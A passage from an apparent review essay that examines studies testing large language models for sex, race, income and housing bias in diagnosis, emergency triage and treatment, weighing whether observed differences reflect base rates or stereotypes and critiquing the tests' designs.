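| Major depression, women | 63% | 74% | 89% | 99% |
| High blood pressure, men | 52% | 51% | 95% | 98% |

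Huang and colleagues kept incomplete records in their totals, which makes some of their published errors look too small. Among the HIV patients generated by Llama 2-13B whose records gave a sex, 99.6% were men, compared with 81% of real patients. Including the 21% of records that gave no sex makes men's share appear only 2 points below the real one. The link with model size was not statistically significant and had exceptions, such as Yi-34B, the largest model, whose ratio for MS was almost exactly right.

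Krieger and colleagues had GPT-4 invent patients with 15 heart and circulation conditions. Men made up 90% of its heart failure patients but are about half of real ones, so choosing the majority sex does not explain this error. GPT-4 seems to have defaulted to men. GPT-4o did somewhat better overall, although 93% of its heart attack patients were men, compared with about 61% of real ones.

Comparing groups with one another can also miss an error that affects all of them. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), four models answered a depression questionnaire as simulated members of the US public. Every group the researchers could check against national survey data scored 2.8 to 5.5 points too high on a scale from 0 to 24.

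### Diagnoses from demographics alone

If a base rate matters most when findings are weak, the extreme case is a patient with no findings. *Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) tested this case with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompt referred to a medical image that wasn't included, gave only the patient's age, sex and race, and asked for a final diagnosis. The right response is to point out that the image is missing.

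For a chest X-ray from a 32-year-old Black man, GPT-5.4 diagnosed sarcoidosis in 77 of 100 runs and Claude in 43. Gemini almost always declined to name a disease. GPT-5.4 also gave this diagnosis to a White woman of the same age in 53 runs, so race was not the only influence. Rewording the prompt changed the answers much less than changing the patient did, so the difference between patients is unlikely to be noise.

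Vohra writes that the experiment can't distinguish bias from accurate knowledge of prevalence, because sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans. Prevalence can explain the direction of the change but not its size, since well under 1% of Black Americans have sarcoidosis and a young adult's chest X-ray is far more likely to be normal or to show an infection. GPT-5.4 seems to have named a disease whose typical patient resembles this one, when it should have named a disease this patient was likely to have.

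Claude's diagnosis also depended on a single word. For a 65-year-old White man, it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 runs when the prompt used "skin mole" and in none when it used "skin lesion". A test that used only one of these terms would have misrepresented the model's behaviour.

### Real heart patients with their sex swapped

Krieger and colleagues also took 50 hospital notes about real patients with heart and circulation problems and made a male and a female version of each. GPT-4o listed ten possible diagnoses for each version, 100 times. The researchers compared where the patient's actual discharge diagnosis appeared on the male and female lists. The repeats account for random variation in the model's answers, which many tests in earlier sections did not.

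The average rank of the correct diagnosis differed significantly between the sexes in 11 of the 50 cases. It was lower for the woman in eight and higher in three. The largest gap was for an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery, which ranked 6.2 on average for the man and 9.1 for the woman. These aneurysms are several times as common in men, so the lower rank for a woman may reflect a real difference in prevalence. It could still be a medical mistake, because a burst aneurysm is often fatal and a scan can find it before it bursts.

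Some of the other differences matter less than they sound. In two of the eight cases, the average rank was worse than tenth for both sexes, which suggests that GPT-4o usually left the correct diagnosis off the list. For coronary artery disease, the average ranks were 3.06 and 3.03. The printed confidence interval for that difference of about 0.04 is 0.86 to 0.89, which is probably missing a minus sign. If so, the interval includes zero, and there may be no difference in average rank.

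In four of the 11 cases, GPT-4o ranked anxiety or panic disorder higher for the woman. This is worrying because doctors have a history of mistaking women's heart disease for anxiety. But anxiety disorders are more common in women, which could justify a small change in rank. Krieger and colleagues describe one of these cases as a misdiagnosis of anxiety instead of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Yet atrial fibrillation had an average rank of 1.25 for the woman, so it nearly always came first, while anxiety averaged 6.5. The evidence would be stronger if anxiety had replaced atrial fibrillation at the top of the list.

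### Fifty vignettes in which sex should not matter

In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) at the University of Oxford tried to avoid these complications by using 50 new vignettes in which the patient's sex carries no information. Clinicians wrote the vignettes, which cover 44 specialties. The researchers tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-chat on them.

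Tsintsiper and colleagues first removed the patient's sex from the vignettes and had four models guess it. GPT-4o mini guessed "female" 70% of the time and Gemini 37%. All four models guessed female every time for psychiatry and male every time for cardiology. A model that has to choose one sex will be right most often if it always picks the more common one, so even a modest difference in prevalence could produce such uniform answers. The researchers argue that prevalence can't explain them, because depression and anxiety are only 1.5 to 2 times as common in women. When they let the models decline to answer, GPT-4o mini always did. The 50 vignettes covered 44 specialties, so the result for a specialty often comes from one patient, however many times the researchers repeated the vignette.

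In the main experiment, the researchers restored the patient's sex and asked for five diagnoses in order of likelihood. They ran each version ten times and kept the five diagnoses with the best median ranks. The table shows how often at least one diagnosis appeared on only the man's list or only the woman's. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are.

| Model | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 |
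|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 66% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 62% | 58% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66% | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 78% | 90% |

Tsintsiper and colleagues treat the 58% to 78% at the middle setting as evidence of sex bias. This assumes that the two lists should be identical, which is a much stronger claim than the one the clinicians checked. The clinicians affirmed that the "initial diagnostic pathway" was the same for both sexes. Two patients can need the same first tests and have the same leading diagnosis but differ in the fourth and fifth possibilities. Suppose two diseases are candidates for fifth place on a man's list, one with a 4% chance and the other with a 3% chance. If the second is 1.7 times as common in women, as depression is, it should be fifth on a woman's list.

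The lists were also more alike than the headline figure suggests. At the middle setting, they agreed on average for the first 2.4 to 2.9 diagnoses before diverging. The study measures overlap as the number of shared diagnoses divided by the number of distinct diagnoses across both lists. Two lists of five that share four diagnoses contain six distinct ones, so their overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. (The paper's example gives 0.80, which is impossible for lists of this length.) The average overlap was 0.66 to 0.78, so lists that differed usually did so by one or two diagnoses.

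The study reports no comparison between two lists for the same sex, so we can't tell how many of the differences are noise. If two diagnoses were equally likely to take fifth place in every vignette, half of all pairs of lists would differ even if sex had no effect. In all four models, mismatches rose by 6 to 28 percentage points from the lowest temperature to the highest. The patients were the same at every temperature, so most of that increase is probably random.

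The mismatches at the lowest temperature are harder to dismiss, but they could still reflect sensitivity to wording. A noise control would need a second set of ten runs for the same patient and another set with a meaningless edit to the vignette. This would be easy to add because the vignettes and code are public. Counting how often a dangerous diagnosis disappears from one patient's list would also help, since that matters more than a change in the fifth-ranked diagnosis.

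### Clear and ambiguous eating disorders

Tests can better separate base rates from stereotypes by varying how clearly the symptoms point to a diagnosis as well as the patient's demographics. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,152 vignettes. Half describe clear anorexia, with severe weight loss, calorie counting and fear of gaining weight. The other half are ambiguous and could also suggest depression or another eating disorder. The patients vary in sex, race, age, income, English proficiency and whether they live in a city.

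If a model uses base rates properly, a patient's demographics should not change its answers in clear cases. In ambiguous cases, its answers should shift towards whatever is more common in the patient's group. A change in a clear case would mean the model gives demographics too much weight, and a change in the wrong direction could not come from real prevalence.

McCalla and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and several cheaper ones, and asked for a single diagnosis. In the clear cases, nearly every answer was anorexia, whoever the patient was, but the ambiguous cases gave very different results.

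| Patients in ambiguous cases | Anorexia | Depression |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 29.8% | 49.1% |
| Women | 17.5% | 37.4% |
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| Black | 15.6% | 62% |
| Latino | 7.4% | 71% |

Anorexia is several times as common in women, yet the models diagnosed it more often in men, though two of the cheaper models, from Meta and Mistral, diagnosed it more often in women. The models also diagnosed depression more often in men, although it is more common in women. Base rates can't explain these reversals. McCalla and colleagues suggest that training against gender stereotypes may have overcorrected the models, but they did not test this.

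The racial differences are much larger than any known difference in prevalence. Their size is hard to interpret, though, because the models had to give one answer. If anorexia and depression are almost equally likely, a slight preference for one can change the answer in most cases.

The results for race and sex together raise a more serious doubt. In 720 ambiguous cases, none of the ten models diagnosed depression in a White woman. White men must therefore account for all the depression diagnoses in White patients, a rate of about 50%. The study's regression shows a lower rate for Black men than for White men, so the rate for Black women must be above 74%. It would be odd for ten models from five companies to share a stereotype that is so strong for women and reversed for men.

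Differences in the vignettes' wording might explain part of the racial gap. McCalla and colleagues say that the clinical text is identical within each matched pair, but they describe the ambiguous text in two ways. In one description the patient seems preoccupied with food, while in the printed example he denies any such preoccupation and has normal body image. The wording could have contributed to the gap if some groups received one version more often than others did. The vignettes are public, so other researchers can check.

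This design would be more informative if researchers asked the model for probabilities instead of a single diagnosis. By the odds formula, a woman's odds of MS should be about three times a man's in both clear and ambiguous cases, provided the findings are equally strong evidence of MS in both sexes. A ratio of 30 would indicate exaggeration, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the patient's sex has no effect on the model's estimate. This interpretation assumes that the probabilities a model gives match the way it chooses a diagnosis, which researchers would have to test separately.

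### Changing sex or race inside the model

Some researchers change how the model represents the patient instead of editing the vignette. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues did this with OLMo-7B, a small open model. They recorded its internal activity as it processed the word "Male" and inserted that activity while it wrote cases about patients with multiple sclerosis. When they amplified the inserted activity, every patient was a man, and the rest of the case hardly changed. Activity from the word "prostate" had the same effect. Race was harder to change because the model's representation of it was more spread out.

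They then used the method on hospital notes about women with anxiety, after removing the words that revealed their sex. OLMo classified the patient as at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often when they made her female rather than male, and 8.3 points more often when they made her Black rather than White. The method avoids the clumsy sentences that word swaps can produce, but someone still has to decide whether a difference is justified. Depression is more common in women, so the 3.5-point gap may be reasonable.

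In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for a case of racial bias that no base rate could justify. In two of Google's Gemma 2 models, they found an internal feature that responded to mentions of Black patients and also to cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison. When they strengthened it, the share of patients the models judged likely to become belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a similar feature for White patients had little effect. The models' written explanations never mentioned race, so a doctor reading them would not have noticed the problem.

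Ahsan and Wallace do not want models to ignore race completely, because that could remove medically useful information. But they argue that prevalence should not influence the answer when the task is to find evidence of a disease in one patient's notes. This is right if the question is what the notes contain, but their prompts asked whether the patient was at risk. A base rate could help answer that question for fibroids, which are more common in Black women.

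Switching off the feature cut the share of Black patients in invented cases of cocaine abuse from 88% to 46%. On real notes and the Q-Pain vignettes, switching off a wider set of race-related features had almost no effect. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of five tasks. In the fifth, on cocaine abuse, the instruction overcorrected and made the model more likely to suspect the White patients.

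## Emergency cases labelled with income, housing and insurance

A patient's income, housing or insurance rarely changes what is wrong with them, but it can determine whether a treatment plan will work. A medicine that needs refrigeration is little use to someone who sleeps in a car. Tests that add such details to emergency cases usually assume that the right answer stays the same. Whether it does depends mostly on which decision the question is about, such as diagnosis or treatment.

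### One patient with pneumonia, four decisions

A 45-year-old man has had a fever and cough for four days, and an X-ray shows pneumonia. He is alert, and his breathing rate, blood pressure and kidney blood test are close to normal. In one version of the case he lives with his wife, and in the other he sleeps on the street.

| Decision | Has a home | Has no home |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Stable, can wait | The same |
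| Diagnosis | Pneumonia | The same, but tuberculosis deserves more thought |
| Treatment | Antibiotic tablets | Usually the same drug, ideally handed to him before he leaves |
| Discharge | Home, with a follow-up visit | Possibly a short hospital stay, or a shelter bed with nursing care |

Most US emergency departments rate urgency with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1 for patients who need immediate life-saving help to 5 for those who need no tests or procedures. A stable patient who needs at least two kinds of resource, such as blood tests and an X-ray, is at level 3. This man is at level 3 with or without a home. If he had slept in the snow and become dangerously cold, his temperature would make him more urgent. The current ESI handbook discusses how racism, bias and stigma can lead to inaccurate triage, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *ENA Updates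 Emergency Severity Index Resources to Improve Patient Triage* (2023).

Medical guidance already separates how ill a patient is from where to treat him. For pneumonia, doctors often use a severity score called CURB-65, which gives one point each for confusion, raised urea in the blood, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. This man scores 0. *Treatment of Community-Acquired Pneumonia* recommends treating patients who score 0 or 1 outside hospital, but also tells doctors to consider barriers, including homelessness. The American Thoracic Society's *ATS GUIDELINES Bundle*, an older quick-reference card, lists being unable to take tablets reliably or get outpatient care as a reason to admit a low-risk patient.

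Doctors appear to consider housing when they decide whom to admit. In *Factors associated with low-acuity hospital admissions in a public safety-net setting*, Panahpour Eslami, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) studied 452 patients at a Seattle hospital whose medical problems alone might not have justified admission. The hospital admitted 86% of the homeless patients and 73% of those with stable housing. After adjustment for other factors, homeless patients had 3.3 times the odds of admission, while the ESI score did not predict admission. Physicians named homelessness as a contributing factor in a third of admissions. A model that admits a homeless patient and sends an otherwise identical housed patient home is therefore not necessarily biased, though the practice may not be ideal, because a hospital bed is an expensive substitute for a place to stay.

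### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, is one of the largest tests of social labels. Its lead author, Mahmud Omar, also led the review of 24 bias studies described earlier. Omar, Soffer and colleagues took 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic, and wrote 32 versions of each with different patient backgrounds. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, nine models gave more than 1.7 million answers about triage priority, diagnostic tests, treatment and mental health evaluation.

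The researchers compared these answers with a baseline from physicians and with the model's own answer to the same case without any label. UCSF's summary, *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, reports that models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations more often for patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. The models also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further testing more often for low-income ones. The main differences remained after correction for multiple comparisons.

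For some LGBTQIA+ labels, the models recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often as the clinical details justified. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports this as six to seven times as often as for other groups, which is a different comparison. Suppose physicians would refer 5% of patients, while a model refers 25% of unlabelled patients and 30% of those with a certain label. The model refers the labelled patients six times as often as physicians would, but only 1.2 times as often as the unlabelled ones. Most of the excess would come from the model referring too many patients regardless of label.

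Those percentages are invented, but models do tend to recommend too much care. Gourabathina and colleagues collected recommendations from ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience and found that most of the five models they tested recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, even on unaltered cases. Comparing a model's answers with its answers to the unlabelled version therefore measures a label's effect better than comparing them with physicians' answers.

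### Should any of the four answers depend on the label?

Omar, Soffer and colleagues assume that the labels should not change any of the four outcomes, because neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences they found. This assumption is safest for triage priority, as long as the question is about urgency. It is less safe if the answer options name a place of care, because someone with no regular doctor may need an emergency department for a problem that another patient could take to a clinic the next day.

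Income is a poor reason to recommend a scan for one patient and no test for another. Since 1986, US law has required nearly all emergency departments to examine every patient who comes in, whether or not they can pay. A doctor may discuss the price of a scan with an uninsured patient, but that is different from deciding that the patient doesn't need one. Housing can occasionally matter, since tuberculosis is much more common among homeless people and a persistent cough is therefore a better reason to give them a chest X-ray.

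None of the labels alone justifies an invasive procedure, but they can affect the choice of medicine. A doctor might prefer a single injection to two weeks of tablets for a patient with nowhere to store them. Housing is also a proper reason for a different answer when the treatment question includes a choice between hospital and home, as it did for the man with pneumonia. Insurance is a worse reason. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a test of three Chinese models, Qwen recommended transferring uninsured patients more often. The US Congress passed the 1986 law partly to stop hospitals from transferring such patients for financial reasons.

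Mental health is the hardest of the four. Depression and anxiety are more common among LGBTQIA+ and homeless people, so those higher rates could justify a few more mental health referrals when the symptoms are vague, but not referring a patient with a broken wrist because he is gay. A test builder could separate these situations by reporting results for cases with and without possible psychological symptoms.

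### The same labels, opposite effects

Members of the same group have since run similar tests on narrower sets of cases. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) used 100 bowel and stomach clinic cases written by a model and reviewed by two senior specialists. Ten models answered each case with no label and with each of 33 labels. The odds of a mental health referral were about 1.5 times as high for low-income and unemployed patients as for unlabelled ones, and 1.6 times as high for Black homeless patients. These increases are much smaller than the sixfold figure, though the cases are also different.

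In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on 100 synthetic emergency cases. Twelve models answered five yes-or-no questions about 34 versions of each case, ten times each, giving 2.04 million answers. This time the models referred homeless patients for mental health care less often than unlabelled patients, by 7.7 percentage points. The largest drop, 12.2 points, was for Black transgender women, whom models in the gastroenterology study had referred more often. The effect of income on scans also differed from the *Nature Medicine* result, with low-income labels raising recommendations for brain imaging by 4.0 points.

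These studies used different models and different cases, so the reversal has no single obvious cause. A label may lead a model to suggest different illnesses depending on the complaint. If a patient is labelled homeless, for example, the model might be more likely to suggest stress as a cause of stomach pain, and alcohol or a head injury as a cause of dizziness. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, an average over many complaints could hide large effects that cancel out.

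It is also unclear whether fewer referrals harmed these patients. Doctors sometimes mistake a stroke for anxiety in a dizzy patient, so a model that looks for a physical cause first may be giving better care. Tessler and colleagues measured how much each answer differed from the answer to the unlabelled case, so their results do not show which answer was right. The differences were smaller in cases with clearer diagnostic information. Both a sensible use of base rates and a prejudice that affects only close decisions would produce that pattern.

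### A single phrase in a triage note

Some researchers add one sentence about the patient's circumstances and ask only for the ESI level, which should avoid the problem of discharge. The wording of that sentence matters a great deal. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) used ChatGPT to help write 32 pairs of phrases, each with a favourable and an unfavourable version. He added them to records of 220 emergency visits and asked GPT-4o mini for a score. In about three-quarters of the pairs, the two versions produced significantly different scores.

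Zhang removed clinical information from the phrases where he noticed it, but some remains. His uninsured patient "reports delaying care due to cost concerns", and an infection left untreated for a week may well be more serious. Another patient left hospital within the past two weeks, which could mean a complication. So a different score could be correct in these pairs.

He also shows how a seemingly neutral detail can disadvantage a group. GPT-4o mini treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity. In the hospital's records, White patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients of the same urgency. A model that gives weight to ambulance arrival would therefore tend to prioritize White patients, even without information about race.

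In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) used plainer phrases, such as "Uninsured; no coverage for medical services". They added one phrase at a time to the notes of 352 visits to a children's emergency department and compared the model's answer with its answer to the original note. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, changed its answer.

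| Phrase added to the note | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Requires an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% |
| Commercial insurance | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| Uninsured | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| Concerns about safety at home | 1.7% | 33.0% |

The two insurance phrases each changed about 20% of the answers, but the model more often rated insured children as less urgent. A count of changes alone would miss this difference. In general, signs of a comfortable life lowered the urgency rating and signs of hardship raised it. As a result, a child with a home and insurance could wait too long.

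Most of these changes cannot be random, because Qwen2.5-7B gave identical answers when the researchers ran the same note five times. Some could still have occurred because text was added, whatever it said. The researchers could have measured this effect by adding a medically irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the child's coat.

Aljohani and colleagues say that language, insurance and housing should not affect the ESI level unless they alter the clinical severity or the available history. For example, if a nurse can't get a proper history from a child's parents without an interpreter, some extra caution is reasonable until one arrives. The researchers treat ambulance arrival, recent hospital stays and safety at home as a separate group of factors that may be clinically relevant, and leave these out of their main measure of bias.

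Models again changed fewer answers when the cases were clearer. The researchers repeated the test on 245 teaching vignettes in the style of the ESI handbook. Adding a phrase about race or language changed 26% of the answers from GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model, compared with 53% on the real notes.

Two other audits add evidence about triage but did not vary social circumstances. *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) changed only sex and race. GPT-4o mini gave White men an average ESI level of 3.05 and Native Hawaiian women a more urgent 2.38. Gourabathina and colleagues changed gender and tone. GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority view in 91.7% of unaltered cases, slightly more often than individual physicians did, but its agreement fell by 10 points when the patient's message became more emotional or colloquial. A similar comparison that varied housing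 or insurance would show whether doctors also change their answers, and for which decisions.

### Barriers to care in ChatGPT Health

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service soon after its January 2026 launch. The study used 60 vignettes in 16 versions each. In half of the versions, the patient mentioned a barrier such as poor insurance, lack of transport or trouble getting time off work. Three physicians from the research team independently set the correct triage levels, with almost perfect agreement. Half of the vignettes had one correct level, and half had two acceptable levels.

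The barriers had no significant effect, but the test could have missed one large enough to matter. The odds of ChatGPT Health recommending care that was not urgent enough could have been anywhere from 0.13 to 1.95 times as high with a barrier as without one. A more serious problem, which affected every kind of patient, was that the service failed to send 52% of the emergencies in the main test to an emergency department.

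The physicians chose their answers on the assumption that barriers to care should not matter, yet the four options combined urgency with a place of care. One option was to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but if a patient says that no clinic will see her without insurance, going to the emergency department may be the only way to do that. A test of urgency alone would have separate questions for how soon she needs care and where she can get it.

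### Telling models to ignore irrelevant details

If a social detail shouldn't affect the answer, one remedy is to tell the model to ignore it. UCSF reports that such a prompt reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases in the *Nature Medicine* study. *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?* (Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz, 2025) tested the idea on six newer models, using two epilepsy vignettes. Each model answered each version of each vignette ten times, for 480 responses in all.

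In the diagnostic vignette, a 32-year-old has had three episodes of collapse and shaking, with normal results on a brain scan and a recording of brain activity. The high-status version of the patient is a male banker from Texas, and the low-status version is an undocumented woman from Mexico in dirty clothes. The researchers counted only epilepsy as correct. They added an instruction to think about the most likely diagnosis "after all irrelevant facts are removed".

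| Model | High status, before | Low status, before | High status, after | Low status, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 | 60% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Kimi-K2 | 40% | 0% | 80% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| All six | 58% | 13% | 68% | 42% |

The instruction reduced the overall gap in diagnosis from 45 to 27 percentage points. In the second vignette, about whether to change a patient's epilepsy medication, it reduced the gap in treatment from 25 to 8 points. Much of this improvement came from Gemini. Without Gemini, the gap fell only from 40 to 32 points in diagnosis and from 16 to 12 in treatment. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the instruction widened the gap in diagnosis from 70 to 100 points.

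Status may not explain all of the gaps before the instruction, because the two patients also differ in sex. The main alternative to epilepsy is functional seizures, which resemble epileptic ones but do not come from abnormal electrical activity in the brain. About three-quarters of patients with functional seizures are women, so a model could reasonably assign them a higher probability in the woman. Her country of origin might matter too, since a tapeworm infection of the brain is a common cause of epilepsy in parts of Latin America, though the normal scan makes this infection unlikely. A fairer comparison would give both patients the same sex and birthplace and change only their job and clothes.

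The instruction also leaves the model to decide which facts are irrelevant, which is the hardest part. Bhansali and colleagues tested it only where they considered every social detail irrelevant, so their results can't show whether a model would keep a detail that matters. For example, a model can safely ignore the housing of the homeless man with pneumonia when judging how urgently he needs a doctor, but not when deciding whether to discharge him with tablets, because he would be going back to the street.

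Aljohani and colleagues went further and wrote a prompt that named the details to ignore, including insurance, housing and safety at home, unless they directly changed the clinical urgency stated in the case. Qwen2.5-7B still raised the urgency in a third of cases after a phrase about safety at home. A version that the researchers had trained on triage records did so in only 3.7%. The trained version changed only 5% of its answers across all the phrases, which makes it much better by the usual measure.

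The model did respond to some additions. It raised the urgency every time the researchers added that the child was having a seizure, and in 93% of cases when they added severe breathing difficulty. But these checks used only obvious medical signs. Danger at home may mean that someone has injured the child and is hiding how badly, which could be a good reason for a nurse to look sooner. The model looks fair because its ratings stay stable, but that stability could also cause it to miss an abused child.

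Removing the details has the same drawback as telling a model to ignore them, although it can be more reliable. In *EQUITRIAGE*, deleting the patient's name, age and gender cut one Gemini model's flip rate from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the level of random variation. A hospital could avoid much of the conflict by asking the model for each decision separately, withholding housing and insurance when it rates urgency and supplying them when it helps plan the patient's discharge.

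## Tests that also reward treating groups differently

Most bias tests would give a perfect score to a model that never considered the patient's sex or race. Screening out cases where sex or race should change the answer removes the ones that could show such a model ignoring a relevant fact. Some researchers have therefore built tests that also require a model to treat groups differently when there is good reason to.

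### Eight sets of paired questions

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 general fairness tests for language models. A model that ignored group differences could satisfy 32 of them. Only three made clear what a good answer was and also required the model to distinguish between groups. Tests that reward identical treatment are more common partly because they are easier to build. A program can swap one group for another and count the changed answers, but deciding which answers should change takes knowledge of the subject.

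The researchers wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, half the questions require distinguishing between two groups and half require treating them the same. For example, one question asks whether a Lakota tribal member or a White American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume contest with a cash prize. The matching question replaces the war bonnet with a tiara, which either person may wear.

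Four of the sets have factual answers about religion in different countries, the make-up of occupations, US discrimination law and grounds for asylum. The other four depend on values the researchers state, and cover harmful assumptions, harmful phrases, help for under-represented groups at work and cultural appropriation. None of the eight is medical, and Wang and colleagues list medical reasons for treating groups differently among the topics they left out.

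They use two scores. Among the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, let A be the number for which the model picks the right group, B the number for which it picks the wrong group, and C the number for which it treats the groups the same. Among the other 1,000, let D and E be the numbers for which it wrongly picks the first or the second group. Then:

difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

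contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

Difference awareness is the share of real distinctions that the model gets right. Contextual awareness falls when the model draws distinctions that aren't there. A model that guesses scores about one third on both.

### Fair models that miss real differences

Wang and colleagues tested ten models from late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored highest on two popular fairness tests, at least 0.95 out of 1, but rarely reached 0.75 on either of the new measures. Models with more general knowledge scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness. This suggests that greater ability alone will not fix the problem, though ten models is a small sample.

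The researchers also tested three of the larger models with four prompts meant to reduce bias. One prompt stated that considering any protected characteristic was illegal. In nearly every set, the prompts lowered difference awareness, even when the question was factual. A model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. The exception was the asylum set, where the prompts may have made models more likely to choose a group that qualified instead of rejecting both.

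By contrast, prompts that encouraged models to recognise differences raised difference awareness on the value-based questions but generally lowered contextual awareness. A similar risk exists in medicine. In *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, adding a single sentence about equity led one model to bring up demographic groups and switch to a wrong diagnosis of Hashimoto's thyroiditis, a thyroid disease. Medical training did not prevent such mentions of demographic groups, which appeared in 19% of the medically trained models' responses.

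### Scoring 200 medical pairs

Suppose a medical test has 100 counterfactual pairs whose answers should change and 100 whose answers should not. The first group might include the starting dose of zolpidem for a man and a woman, and the second might include how cisplatin attacks a tumour. A pair counts as correct only if the model gives the right answer for both patients.

One hypothetical model ignores demographics and is otherwise always right. A second changes its answer in every pair, and the change is correct whenever one is due. A third gets 80 of the first 100 pairs right, changes its answer in the wrong direction in five, and fails to change it in the other 15. It also changes ten answers that should have stayed the same.

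| Model | Score on a test of unchanged answers only | Difference awareness | Contextual awareness | Correct pairs out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores demographics | 100% | 0% | Undefined (0/0) | 100 |
| Always reacts | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100 |
| Usually right | 90% | 80% | 89% | 170 |

The usual kind of test ranks the model that ignores demographics above the one that is usually right, and the two-sided test reverses that order. But the first two models get the same total on the two-sided test, so a test builder should report the score for each half.

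Contextual awareness also depends on the mix of questions. If only 20 of the 200 pairs called for a change, the third model would get 16 of them right and wrongly change its answer on 18 of the other 180. Its contextual awareness would fall from 89% to 47%, even though it behaved the same way. A clinic's mix could be very different from a test's, so it would be simplest to report the share correct for each kind of pair, here 80% for those that call for a change and 90% for those that don't.

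Difference awareness counts a change in the wrong direction the same as a missed change, and contextual awareness leaves it out. In medicine, such a change can be worse than no change. A model that recommended 10 mg of zolpidem for the woman and 5 mg for the man would be right to vary the dose by sex but would reverse the doses on the US label.

Wang and colleagues' questions also name both groups and ask the model to choose between them, which is a strong hint that a difference might matter. Paired medical questions should instead each describe one patient, as a doctor would.

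### Is the problem a habit of equal treatment?

Models may miss real differences because they don't know about them. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) argues, however, that models often have the necessary awareness but fall back on the simpler rule of treating everyone the same.

The proposed remedy is a prompt with two steps. The first step gives the model two principles from the philosopher John Rawls. The liberty principle gives everyone equal basic rights, and the difference principle allows inequalities that most benefit the least advantaged. The model decides whether group membership is relevant and answers only "liberty" or "difference". In the second step, it answers the original question.

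The researchers tried this on ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, using only Wang and colleagues' four value-based question sets. Across the 40 pairings of model and question set, the prompt gave the highest difference awareness of five methods in 28. The table shows approximate averages for both halves of each set, calculated from the published scores.

| Question set | Distinction due: direct answer | Distinction due: two steps | Equal treatment due: direct answer | Equal treatment due: two steps |
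|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 33% | 52% | 25% | 28% |
| Harmful phrases | 24% | 53% | 96% | 91% |
| Help for under-represented groups | 57% | 85% | 53% | 25% |
| Cultural appropriation | 43% | 54% | 87% | 75% |

Overall accuracy rose by 11 to 12 percentage points in the first two sets. In the last two, the models correctly identified more real differences but added about as many false ones, so overall accuracy barely changed.

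The table also gives reason to doubt that a habit of equal treatment explains the results. Such a habit would explain why models that answered directly did well on questions about harmful phrases and cultural appropriation when equal treatment was right. It would not explain why they got only a quarter of the questions about harmful assumptions right when equal treatment was also the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues do offer some evidence for the habit from the internal activity of seven smaller models. In six of them, activity during direct answers leaned towards equal treatment in more than 70% of cases. But they identified the relevant parts of each model by switching the label between "liberty" and "difference", so some of that activity may reflect the words themselves.

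The first step failed most clearly on the questions about help for under-represented groups. Eight of the ten models labelled more than 96% of these questions "difference", when half should have been "liberty". When the researchers supplied the correct label, average accuracy on this set rose from 55% to 77%. On the first two sets, the correct label improved accuracy by only about one point, so the prompt did not help there by making the models judge relevance well.

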